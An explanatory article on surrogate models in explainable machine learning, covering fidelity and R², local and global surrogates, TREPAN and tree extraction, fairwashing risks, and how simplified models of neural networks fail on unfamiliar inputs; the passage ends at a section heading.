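# What surrogate models can and cannot explain

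## What is a surrogate model, and what can it be asked about?

A surrogate model is a model that people build to imitate another model, called the target, so that they can study the surrogate instead. The target may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, a combination of several hundred decision trees, or a physics simulation that runs for days. The surrogate is simpler than the target, or at least easier to access. It might be a short flowchart, a formula with a handful of terms, or an openly available language model that researchers examine in place of one whose owner won't let them look inside.

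Engineers, insurers, regulators and AI researchers all use surrogates for much the same reason. The target gives answers, but nobody can see by looking at it how those answers depend on its inputs. A person can read a short flowchart, but whether a statement that is true of the flowchart is also true of the target depends a good deal on the kind of statement.

### How to build one

Suppose a lender has trained a neural network on its past loans. The network takes in facts about a borrower and returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. The lender's staff can't work out from the network's internal numbers how it treats late payments, so an analyst builds a surrogate. She picks a set of borrowers, records the network's score for each, and fits a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) to those scores.

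That last step distinguishes a surrogate from an ordinary credit model, which learns from who repaid and who defaulted. The surrogate learns from the network's scores, so the analyst doesn't need the repayment records to fit it. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the same method for car insurance pricing, where the surrogate is fitted to the complex model's predictions. In the notation of *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), the target model f learns from pairs (X, y) of inputs and real outcomes, while the surrogate learns from pairs (Xₛ, f(Xₛ)) of inputs and the target's outputs. The inputs Xₛ can be the ones the target learned from, but they don't have to be.

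In fact they don't have to be real at all, because the network will score any borrower the analyst cares to make up. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN around this freedom. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data towards the bottom of the tree, since every question divides the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN generates extra examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and has the network classify them. It draws the value of each feature at random, following how common the values are in the training data. (It draws the features separately, so some of the invented cases may combine values that no real case would.)

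The analyst's tree for the lender might first split borrowers by whether they made two or more late payments last year. Those who did get a score of 50. The rest get 30 if debt payments take more than 40% of their income, and 10 otherwise. Each score is the average of the network's scores for the borrowers in that group.

| Borrower | Late payments | Debt payments, share of income | Network's score | Tree's score | What happened |
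|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15% | 8 | 10 | repaid |
| B | 1 | 30% | 12 | 10 | defaulted |
| C | 0 | 45% | 26 | 30 | repaid |
| D | 1 | 55% | 34 | 30 | repaid |
| E | 2 | 25% | 44 | 50 | repaid |
| F | 4 | 35% | 56 | 50 | defaulted |

### Fidelity and R²

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's, on a stated set of inputs and by a stated measure. For yes-or-no decisions, the obvious measure is the share of cases on which the two agree, which is how Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity. With the cut-off at 40, the network and the tree both reject E and F and accept the other four, so the tree's decisions have 100% fidelity on these borrowers.

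For numerical scores the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The network's six scores average 30, and the squares of their distances from 30 add up to 1,712. The squares of the gaps between the tree's scores and the network's add up to 112. R² is therefore 1 − 112/1,712, or about 0.93. A perfect copy would get 1, and a surrogate that gave everybody the average score of 30 would get 0. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends R² in *Annexe 3*, a guide to explanation methods, as a measure of how well a surrogate approximates the original.

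None of this arithmetic uses the last column of the table. Comparing scores or decisions with what happened gives accuracy, which is different from fidelity, although the formula can be the same. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as the accuracy calculation with the black box's predictions in place of the real values. The network was wrong about two of the six borrowers. It would have accepted B, who defaulted, and refused E, who repaid. The tree makes the same two mistakes, as a faithful imitation should. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure both fidelity and accuracy by computing R² once against the black box's score and once against the real outcome.

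They also compute it on cases that played no part in building the explanation. Here, the analyst chose the tree's three numbers to suit these six borrowers, so the tree may match the network less closely on others. Suppose four new people apply, and the network gives them 14, 20, 40 and 46 while the tree gives them 10, 30, 30 and 50. R² is now about 0.67, and the two models lead to different lending decisions for the third applicant. Only the inputs have changed, so a fidelity figure means little unless one knows which inputs it came from. It is harder to say what a high figure guarantees, even on new cases.

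### Global and local surrogates

The lender's tree is a global surrogate, which means the analyst wants it to imitate the network over the whole range of borrowers. A local surrogate is meant to imitate the target only near one input. For example, borrower E, at 44, is just over the line, and the analyst may want to know only how the network behaves near E.

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the common method. The first step is to generate a neighbourhood of cases similar to E, perhaps with one late payment more or fewer, or a slightly different debt burden. The next is to get the network's score for each case and fit a simple model to the results, optionally giving more weight to the cases closest to E. The simple model might be a formula that starts at 44 and adds 8 points for each further late payment and 0.3 points for each extra percentage point of income that goes on debt. Methods in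 this family, the best known of which is LIME, differ mainly in how they generate and weight the neighbours.

A complicated function can look simple close up, much as a winding road is nearly straight over ten metres. A formula far too crude for the whole population may therefore fit well among people like E. In exchange, the analyst gives up coverage, the range of inputs over which the surrogate is supposed to hold, so E's formula may be useless for borrower A. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage as a matter of degree, from "everyone" to "this one person", and weigh it against the analyst's other aims of high fidelity and a model simple enough to read.

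### Surrogates fitted to internal activity

So far, the analyst has needed only the network's inputs and outputs. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls such methods model-agnostic. If the lender replaced the network with another kind of model, the analyst would follow the same steps.

Other surrogates imitate the target's internal activity. When a neural network processes an input, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers with access to the network can record those numbers and fit a surrogate to them. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) distinguishes a conventional surrogate, which only has to approximate the target's output, from a structured surrogate, which also has to approximate some part of the target's internal structure. The paper's own surrogate approximates a language model's verdicts on true-or-false statements, using signals from the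 model's intermediate layers. A transcoder, another surrogate of internal activity, is a sparse network trained to reproduce the output of one layer of a larger network from that layer's input. Building these surrogates requires access to the target's internals, which a lender renting its scoring model from a vendor may not have.

### Emulators

Engineers use the word "surrogate" for a fast approximation of a slow simulation, also called an emulator or metamodel. For example, an engineer may need to compare thousands of wing shapes using an airflow simulation that takes hours for each one. She runs the simulation on a limited number of well-chosen shapes, then fits an emulator to the results to estimate the rest. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses "surrogate" in this sense, and not for the simplified, readable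 proxy used in explainable machine learning.

Engineers use the analyst's method to build an emulator, fitting a model to inputs and recorded answers. The emulator has to be fast, but it doesn't have to be readable. Common choices are Gaussian processes (a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty estimate to each prediction), random forests and neural networks. The last two can be about as opaque as the simulation they replace. Engineers who want to understand the results then apply explanation methods to the emulator. The explanation describes an approximation of the simulation, and may itself be approximate.

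People also start out knowing more about the simulation than about the lender's network. Somebody wrote the simulation's equations, or, if it simulates a crowd or a market, the rules each simulated person follows. The engineer can read these but doesn't know what overall behavior they produce. The network's rules came from training rather than from a person, so even its intermediate steps are unknown.

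### Behaviour, mechanism and the world

Here are three questions the lender might ask.

- Does the network give higher scores to people with more late payments?
- Does the network first combine income and debts into something like a measure of financial strain, and then base the score on that?
- Do late payments make people more likely to default?

The question about higher scores concerns the target's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Anyone who can query the network can collect evidence about this. The question about financial strain concerns the target's mechanism, meaning the intermediate steps by which it computes its output. Two networks can match on every borrower's score but compute it by different steps, just as two people can multiply 18 by 5 by different methods and both get 90. The question about defaulting concerns borrowers in the world, and it would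 have an answer even if the lender had never built a network.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain in which the trained model approximates some phenomenon in the world and the explanation approximates the trained model. They call the explanation a "model of" the model to emphasize that it is one step further from the world. Reliability is checked by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, which for the lender means comparing the network's scores with the repayment records. Faithfulness is checked by comparing the explanation with the model, here the tree with the network. *Methods Overview* adds the data to the chain as another layer, which matters for a lender because its records show repayment only for people it lent to.

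An analyst who sees that the tree splits first on late payments may report that "late payments drive risk". She could mean that the network's scores rise with late payments, that some internal step in the network tracks them, or that paying late leads people to default. Each claim needs different evidence, but her wording doesn't show which one she means.

### Averages, single cases and what-ifs

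Questions also differ in how many cases they cover. "How much does the score rise, on average, with each late payment?" is about all borrowers, while "Why did the network give E a 44?" is about one. In some places, the law requires lenders to answer the second kind. A US lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A reason that holds for most refused applicants doesn't explain E's refusal if the network refused E on other grounds.

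A what-if question is about the effect of a change, such as whether E's score would have dropped below 40 with one late payment instead of two. The tree predicts a drop to 10. The analyst can also get the new score without a surrogate, by running the altered E through the network itself.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives an idea of what people want to know about models in practice. It sorts more than 50 user questions into nine groups, based on interviews with 20 designers covering 16 applications of machine learning. One group is about how the model works overall, and another is about why it made a given prediction. Four more cover why the result wasn't different, what would produce a different one, what could change without affecting the result, and what happens if an input changes. The other three are about the model's performance, its training data and the scope of its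 output. A table suggests methods for each group. It lists tree surrogates for explaining how the model works overall and LIME for explaining a single prediction. The methods for "what if" questions all query the target with altered inputs.

What-if questions can also be about the world, and their wording is especially easy to misread. "What if E had made only one late payment?" may be about how the network would score E's form with that number changed. It may also be about whether someone in E's position who managed to pay on time would then be more likely to repay the loan. The analyst can answer the first question by running the network again, but she needs evidence about borrowers to answer the second.

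## What does a high fidelity score guarantee?

Suppose the analyst improves her tree until it has an R² of 0.99 on thousands of borrowers not used to build it. She then knows that, for similar borrowers, the tree's scores are usually close to the network's. Some other claims about the network follow by arithmetic, but many that seem equally safe do not, including claims about whether its score rises or falls when an input changes slightly.

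### A near-perfect score with the wrong slope

Take a target with a single input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

f(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x).

The graph of f is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. An obvious surrogate is the line without the ripple, g(x) = x. f and g never differ by more than 0.02. The squared difference averages about 0.0002, and the variance of f is about 0.083, so R² is 1 − 0.0002/0.083, or about 0.998.

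For about a third of all inputs, the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign, so a small increase in x raises g but lowers f. The slope of g is 1 everywhere. The slope of f is 1 + 2 cos(100x), which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative whenever cos(100x) is below −½. For example, raising x from 0.025 to 0.040 lowers f from 0.037 to 0.025, while g goes up.

A higher score wouldn't have ruled this out. If the ripple is ten times smaller and ten times faster, giving f(x) = x + 0.002 sin(1000x), R² rises to 0.99998 and the slopes are as wrong as before. R² compares the two models' outputs at one input at a time, but a slope depends on how outputs differ between neighbouring inputs.

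Large changes in x are safer. If two models never differ by more than 0.02, their answers to "how much does the output rise between these two inputs?" differ by at most 0.04. That is enough to reverse the direction over a step of 0.015, but over a step of 0.5 it is a minor error. (This argument needs the largest gap between the models, and R² reflects only an average.)

In *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator*, Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026) fitted equations to an emulator that predicts how hydrogen gas in the universe absorbs light from distant quasars, given 11 parameters such as the density of matter. The equations could reproduce the emulator's values well and still get its slopes wrong. Cosmologists need the slopes to forecast how precisely a survey could measure each parameter. When the researchers also penalized errors in slope during fitting, they got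 equations with accurate slopes for 9 of the 11 parameters. The other two had effects that were weak or hard to tell apart from those of other parameters.

### Picking the best candidate

Engineers often use a surrogate to search for the best of many designs, and R² is also a poor guide to whether that search will succeed. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the surrogate's top choice is the worst candidate. Suppose 10,000 designs range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the surrogate scores every one correctly except the worst, which it scores at 1.01. R² is about 0.999, yet picking the design with the highest predicted score yields the worst one. A search for high scores tends to find the designs that the surrogate overrates, so even rare errors can matter a lot.

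A surrogate with a low fidelity score can still make good picks. One that doubles every score and adds 50 has a very low R², but it picks the right design every time because it leaves the order unchanged. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate's picks are always close to the best available if and only if it never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values are far apart.

They also fitted 432 surrogates on three design tasks for which they already knew every right answer. In one condition, the rank correlation between R² and the quality lost by using the surrogate's picks was only 0.33. A test that imitates the search worked much better. In this test, they take the surrogate's top pick from a random pool and check its true value. The results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 with how well the search went, depending partly on how many checks they ran.

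### What follows for averages

For averages, a fidelity score does provide a guarantee, and its strength depends on the size of the group. Let r be the root-mean-square error, which one gets by squaring the surrogate's error on each case, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Let p be the share of cases that belong to some group. As Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out, the overall squared error is a weighted average of the errors in separate regions:

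r² = p × (mean squared error in the group) + (1 − p) × (mean squared error outside it).

The last term can't be negative, so the mean squared error in the group is at most r²/p. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Therefore

size of the average error in the group ≤ r/√p.

Suppose the model outputs probabilities and the surrogate's root-mean-square error against it, r, is 0.05. Over the whole population (p = 1), the surrogate's average differs from the model's by at most 0.05. The limit rises to 0.1 for a group that makes up a quarter of the population, and to 0.5 for a group that makes up 1%.

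A high overall fidelity score guarantees almost nothing about any particular decision. A surrogate that matches the model exactly for 99% of borrowers and predicts a probability 0.5 too low for the rest has a root-mean-square error of 0.05. With 10,000 borrowers, that score guarantees only that the error for any one of them is at most 5, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

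A surrogate with high fidelity can still misrepresent the difference between groups, even when the groups are large. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a network accepts 58 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. For every 100 applicants of each sex, a surrogate might refuse 8 men the network accepts and accept 8 women it refuses. The surrogate would agree with the network on 92% of applicants but accept men and women at the same rate.

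People could deliberately build a high-fidelity surrogate that makes a discriminatory model look fair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) tested how much fairer such surrogates could look on four datasets. They were less than half as unfair as the models they imitated, by the fairness measures used, while their fidelity stayed above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%.

Fidelity can also differ between groups without anyone intending it. In one case in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), a decision tree's fidelity differed by 8.1% between male and female patients, although the target's performance differed by only 3.6%. An analyst who cares about a particular group should measure fidelity within it. If she has only the overall figure, she can fall back on the limit of r/√p.

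### Which inputs, and which measure?

Engineering students learn to replace sin x with x when the angle is small. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) argue in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* that no one can say what the fidelity of that approximation is without specifying a range of angles. Up to about 14 degrees, the approximation is within 1% of the true value. At 180 degrees, it gives 3.14 instead of 0.

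Even within an agreed range, a fidelity score depends on how often the test samples each part. Burger trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points, chose 50 locations near the boundary, and fitted a simple local surrogate around each. The surrogates' mean squared error was 0.054 across the full neighbourhoods, but 0.109 close to the points they were meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test cases fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

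The explanation itself can change with the size of the region. On the same kind of crescent-shaped data, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted surrogates to regions of different sizes around one point. The surrogate's coefficient for one of the two inputs was positive in the widest region and negative in the narrower ones.

R² also depends on the inputs in another way, because it measures errors against the spread of the target's outputs. Suppose the lender's tree is typically off by 4 points. If the network's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 0.96. Among borrowers near the cut-off, where the standard deviation might be 5 points, the same error gives an R² of 0.36. The lender may well care most about these borrowers, since a small error can change the decision.

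Something similar happens when researchers use one language model as a stand-in for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly 11 models favoured one answer over the other on a set of true-or-false questions. The squared correlation between Llama 3 8B, whose internals are open to researchers, and GPT-4o, whose internals are not, was 0.66 over all the questions. It was only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was "false". Much of the agreement came from both models telling true statements from false ones.

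Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the two models' answers. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. An open model can therefore predict a closed model's answers fairly well but show much less reliably which parts of the prompt those answers depend on.

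High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks. Several matched their network closely but predicted the data less accurately than an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data.

A low score can also mislead. Taylor and colleagues compare a model that predicts coin tosses correctly half the time with one that is right 20% of the time. The second is less accurate but much more informative, because anyone who knows its record can reverse its predictions and be right 80% of the time.

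### Questions, surrogates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general framework for stating what a surrogate is supposed to match. (The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" using the standard analysis of the time.) In this framework, a researcher who wants to explain a model has to specify:

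- a distribution of questions, meaning which questions about the target the surrogate should answer and how much weight each gets
- a class of admissible surrogates, such as decision trees with at most three endpoints
- a measure of error, which gives the distance between the surrogate's answer and the target's.

A surrogate's overall error is then its average error over the questions, with the chosen weights. In symbols, if q is a question, D is the measure of error and e is the surrogate, then

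L(e) = average over q of D(target's answer to q, e's answer to q).

Ordinary fidelity is the special case where every question is "what is the output for this input?" We can also ask about a slope, or about what the network would output if someone set one of its internal values by hand. As a surrogate for the rippled function, the line g(x) = x has an average error of about 0.01 on outputs but about 1.3 on slopes.

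The residual error is the error of the best surrogate in the class. If it's large, no surrogate in the class can answer the questions well, and the researcher needs a richer class or easier questions. If it's small, at least one surrogate does well, but several may do equally well and differ in other ways. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one surrogate achieves the lowest error, ignoring any differences the researcher decided in advance not to count.

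Suppose a lender sends a reminder letter after every late payment and records the number of late payments and the number of letters. Its network computes the score as 10 + 8 × late payments. One candidate surrogate is that same formula, and another is 10 + 8 × letters. The two counts are equal for every real borrower, so both surrogates have zero error on the lender's records. The explanation isn't identifiable from these records, and more of the same kind won't help. An analyst can find out which formula is right by testing a made-up borrower with two late payments and no letters. The network gives this borrower a score of 26, while the formula based on letters gives 10, so that formula is wrong.

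When some surrogates answer every question perfectly, an analyst can't get closer to a unique explanation by dropping a question. Those surrogates still answer the remaining questions perfectly, and any surrogate that failed only on the dropped question now does too. For instance, if the analyst drops the made-up borrower, the formula based on letters counts as a perfect surrogate again.

This argument requires at least one perfect surrogate. If every surrogate makes mistakes, dropping a question can break a tie. Suppose surrogate P is wrong only on the first question and surrogate Q is wrong only on the second, by the same amount. If the analyst drops the second question, Q scores higher than P because she no longer tests it where it fails, although she has learned nothing new about the target.

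Narrowing the class of surrogates can also produce a unique answer. If the analyst excludes every formula that uses letters, only the formula based on late payments remains. There may be good reasons for such a restriction, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state it, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. The paper also recommends reporting all the explanations when several remain. The same problem affects explanations of a network's internal workings, because different parts of the network may each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

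Near-ties are common in practice. Burger fitted local surrogates to a random forest trained on census data, then refitted them after shuffling each feature's values among the sampled people, which breaks up the relationships between features. The feature with the largest coefficient changed in 20% of cases, but the surrogates' mean squared error on nearby real people rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Some of the changes in the top feature were due to chance, since a second sample drawn in the original way changed it in 8% of cases.

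### Unfamiliar inputs

A limit similar to the one on group averages applies when the population changes over time. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the mean squared error can grow by at most a factor of k, and the root-mean-square error by at most √k. Suppose young borrowers go from 5% of the lender's applicants to 20%, and applicants within each age group are much like before. The tree's root-mean-square error can then at most double. But if the lender starts getting applicants of a kind that never appeared in the test, there is no limit on the error, and the analyst has to measure fidelity again on the new applicants.

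In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters for neural networks. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the right closing bracket, which might be far from its opening bracket. After training, they made no errors on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and almost none on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

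Friedman and colleagues then simplified each model's attention step, which compares lists of numbers to determine how much each earlier symbol contributes. In one simplification, they used 1,000 training strings to find the few directions in which these lists vary most, and discarded the rest. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often differed from the original, which still got almost all of them right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original. The simplified lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that the original relied on in harder cases.

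Another simplification, which made the model give all its attention to the single highest-scoring symbol, had the opposite flaw. It closely matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. This simplification didn't use any training strings, so a poor choice of fitting data can't explain the mismatch.

They also trained somewhat larger models to predict the next character in Java programs, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was widest when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier in the program. One attention component seemed to copy such names, and simplifying it reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But agreement was not clearly lower on Java programs with unusually deep nesting, perhaps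 because the surrounding code gave other clues about which bracket came next. It is hard to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will reduce agreement.

Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one component at a time, but later work has found similar problems in larger models. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied transcoders and sparse autoencoders in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activity from that same activity. In a toy network, the reconstruction error grew steadily as they moved the inputs further from those used for fitting.

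They then gave language models prompts designed to provoke false statements, and measured how much cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, changed when a transcoder's output replaced the real layer's. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the change was 0.047. Adjusting the transcoder with about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on the new text reduced this to 0.001. For Pythia-1.4B, which is about ten times larger, the same procedure only reduced it from 0.035 to 0.028. Adjusting a transcoder on new inputs can therefore remove much of the change in prediction error, but not reliably.

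*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested circuits, which are small parts of a network that can still perform a task when researchers disable the rest. One task was to read a list of which object is in which box and name the object in a given box. In one model, a circuit found using questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on such questions, where 1 means it matches the full network. On questions about the eighth object, it scored 0.27.

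Rai and colleagues made 136 such comparisons between variants of the same task, across three models. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of them. In 86, only one of the two circuits carried over, and in 7, neither did.

The circuit that scores better on familiar inputs can even be the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task, ranking them by faithfulness score and by performance on held-out examples. The two rankings sometimes disagreed. In one setting, when they disagreed, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the held-out examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

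## What overall patterns in a model's behaviour can a surrogate show?

A global surrogate with high fidelity gets averages over large groups roughly right, so it is best suited to questions about tendencies. The lender's analyst might want to know whether the network's scores usually rise with late payments, or whether the network applies a different rule to some borrowers. A formula with one coefficient per input can show whether scores usually rise. She needs something like a decision tree to find the different rules, and even a tree can miss them.

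### TREPAN, step by step

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN for networks that sort cases into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. The program first replaces the label on every training example with the network's answer. It then starts a decision tree with a single endpoint and repeatedly chooses which endpoint to split and what question to split it by.

It picks the endpoint where a split could raise the tree's overall fidelity the most. For each endpoint n, it computes

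f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of all cases that end up there and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. Suppose one endpoint receives 40% of borrowers and matches the network on 90% of them. Its f is 0.04. Another receives only 10% but matches on just half, so its f is 0.05 and TREPAN splits it first.

TREPAN chooses the question by first gathering at least 1,000 cases that reach the endpoint, generating artificial ones if there are too few. It finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The final question can be "are at least m of these n conditions true?" A lender's tree might have a branch for borrowers who meet at least two of three conditions: a recent late payment, heavy debts and a new job. An ordinary tree would need several questions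 in a row to express that.

TREPAN stops splitting an endpoint once further queries show, with at least 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer from the network. It stops growing the tree altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions. They tested both TREPAN and C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the real labels, on four tasks.

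| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN's tree | Accuracy: C4.5's tree | Questions: TREPAN | Questions: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters (DNA that starts a gene) | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

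TREPAN's trees were smaller than C4.5's on every task and also more accurate, although the difference in accuracy on promoters could be due to chance. The size comparison slightly favours TREPAN, because one of its questions can contain several conditions. The trees described some networks better than others. On both DNA tasks, the tree disagreed with the network more often than the network was wrong, so a reader couldn't rely on the tree to learn what kinds of DNA the network gets wrong.

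### Sampling where the tree needs it

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) made the invented cases more realistic than TREPAN's by fitting overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the real data. Their program picks a cluster and draws a whole case from it, which preserves some of the relationships between features.

Bastani and colleagues generate cases for each branch of the tree using a method they call active sampling. They calculate how likely each cluster is to produce a case that meets the branch's conditions, pick a cluster at random in proportion to that likelihood, and draw values only from the permitted ranges. Generating cases freely and discarding the unsuitable ones would be inefficient deep in the tree, where a branch has many conditions. If there are five unrelated conditions and a quarter of all cases meet each one, only about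 one case in a thousand meets all five.

They compared their trees with those of CART, another standard tree-growing program, on 12 combinations of dataset and target. Theirs had higher fidelity every time, though not always by much. For the six that involved sorting cases into classes, they measured fidelity with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For a random forest (a combination of many trees) trained on prostate cancer data, CART's tree scored 0.818 and theirs scored 0.900. For a forest trained on skin disease data, the scores were much closer, at 0.967 and 0.970.

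A second run can produce a different tree even when fidelity is high. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one forest that predicted diabetes risk, using 2,000 sampled cases for each question. On average, two of these trees had the same question at 52% of corresponding positions, compared with 22% for an older method that generates cases and discards the unsuitable ones. Even with 20,000 cases per question, the figures were only 67% and 25%. It is therefore better to extract several trees and rely on the patterns that recur.

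The coefficients of linear surrogates can also be unstable. *φ-Table* (2025) refitted linear surrogates repeatedly on several datasets. At only moderate fidelity, the coefficients were stable on data about concrete strength but unstable on data about California house prices. The paper recommends reporting fidelity and stability together.

Bastani and colleagues also directly checked whether surrogates give the right answers to questions about overall patterns, which is rarely done. For a study with 46 graduate students, they had written questions about the diabetes forest, such as whether it classifies patients above a certain age as high-risk. They computed the forest's own answers to four of these questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and those from a list of if-then rules fitted to the same forest matched on three. Four questions are very few, but more tests like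 this would be useful because they measure what readers of a surrogate want to know.

### Size, fidelity and coverage

A larger tree can match the target more closely but is harder to read. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measured this for trees that have a linear formula at each endpoint instead of a single number. In one simulation, the effect of one input grew gradually as another increased, and the target was a boosted-tree model trained on the simulated data. Surrogate trees with an average of 2.3 endpoints had an R² of 0.963 on new cases. R² was 0.981 with an average of 7.3 endpoints and 0.991 with 14.3.

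Which of these trees is best depends on how much weight the analyst gives to simplicity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the choice as minimizing a loss of fidelity plus λ times a measure of complexity. The analyst has to choose λ, because nothing about the target determines it. If the loss is 1 − R² and the complexity is the number of endpoints, the smallest tree is best at λ = 0.01, the tree with 7.3 endpoints at λ = 0.002, and the largest at λ = 0.001.

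A reader could also easily mistake the boundaries between the extra endpoints for thresholds in the target. The effect in this simulation changed smoothly, so every boundary in the larger trees came from approximating a slope with steps.

A surrogate can sometimes have perfect fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest or boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree that always gives the same output. That tree may still be far too large to read. The survey also points out that programs for finding optimal trees can learn from a target's outputs as easily as from real labels. Such programs could find the best surrogate of a given size, whereas TREPAN only chooses the best next question at each step.

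The other way to keep a tree small is to have it cover less. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a tree with seven endpoints that agreed with a toy target on 92% of a grid of points, and argue that a smaller tree could agree as closely over a smaller region. But a surrogate for one small region can't show an overall pattern. *Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests combining local and global surrogates, reporting the share of cases where the fit is acceptable, and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

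### An average that hides a split

Suppose each additional credit card raises the network's score by 1 point for salaried borrowers, who are 80% of the total, and lowers it by 1 point for the self-employed, who are the other 20%. The number of cards has the same distribution in both groups. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for cards, and the best value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6.

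This is correct as an average. If every borrower got one more card, the average score would rise by 0.6. But no individual borrower's score would rise by 0.6, and for one borrower in five it would fall. Adding employment status to the formula as another input wouldn't help, because the formula would still have one coefficient for cards.

A fidelity score may or may not reveal the problem. If cards accounted for all the variation in scores, the surrogate's R² would be 0.36 and the analyst would know something was wrong. But if other inputs account for 63 times as much variation as cards do, and the surrogate reproduces their effects exactly, R² is 1 − 0.64/64, or 0.99, and the coefficient for cards is still +0.6.

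The average also depends on who is in the sample. If the number of cards has the same mean in both groups but twice the standard deviation among the self-employed, each self-employed borrower has four times the influence on the slope. The coefficient becomes (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4)/(0.8 + 0.2 × 4), which is zero. The analyst might report that cards don't matter, even though they affect every borrower's score.

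In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on real data to predict hourly rentals in a bike-sharing scheme, then summarized it with one average curve for each input. Together, the curves reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. The curve for the hour of the day averaged two different patterns, because the predictions had two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. Using separate curves for different kinds of day, and splitting the temperature curve in a similar way, raised the share of variance reproduced to 90.2%.

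Their software looks for such splits by measuring how far the effects in individual cases differ from the average curve. In the credit card example, the average effect is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. An analyst who saw both numbers would know not to apply the average to individual borrowers.

### When does a tree expose the split?

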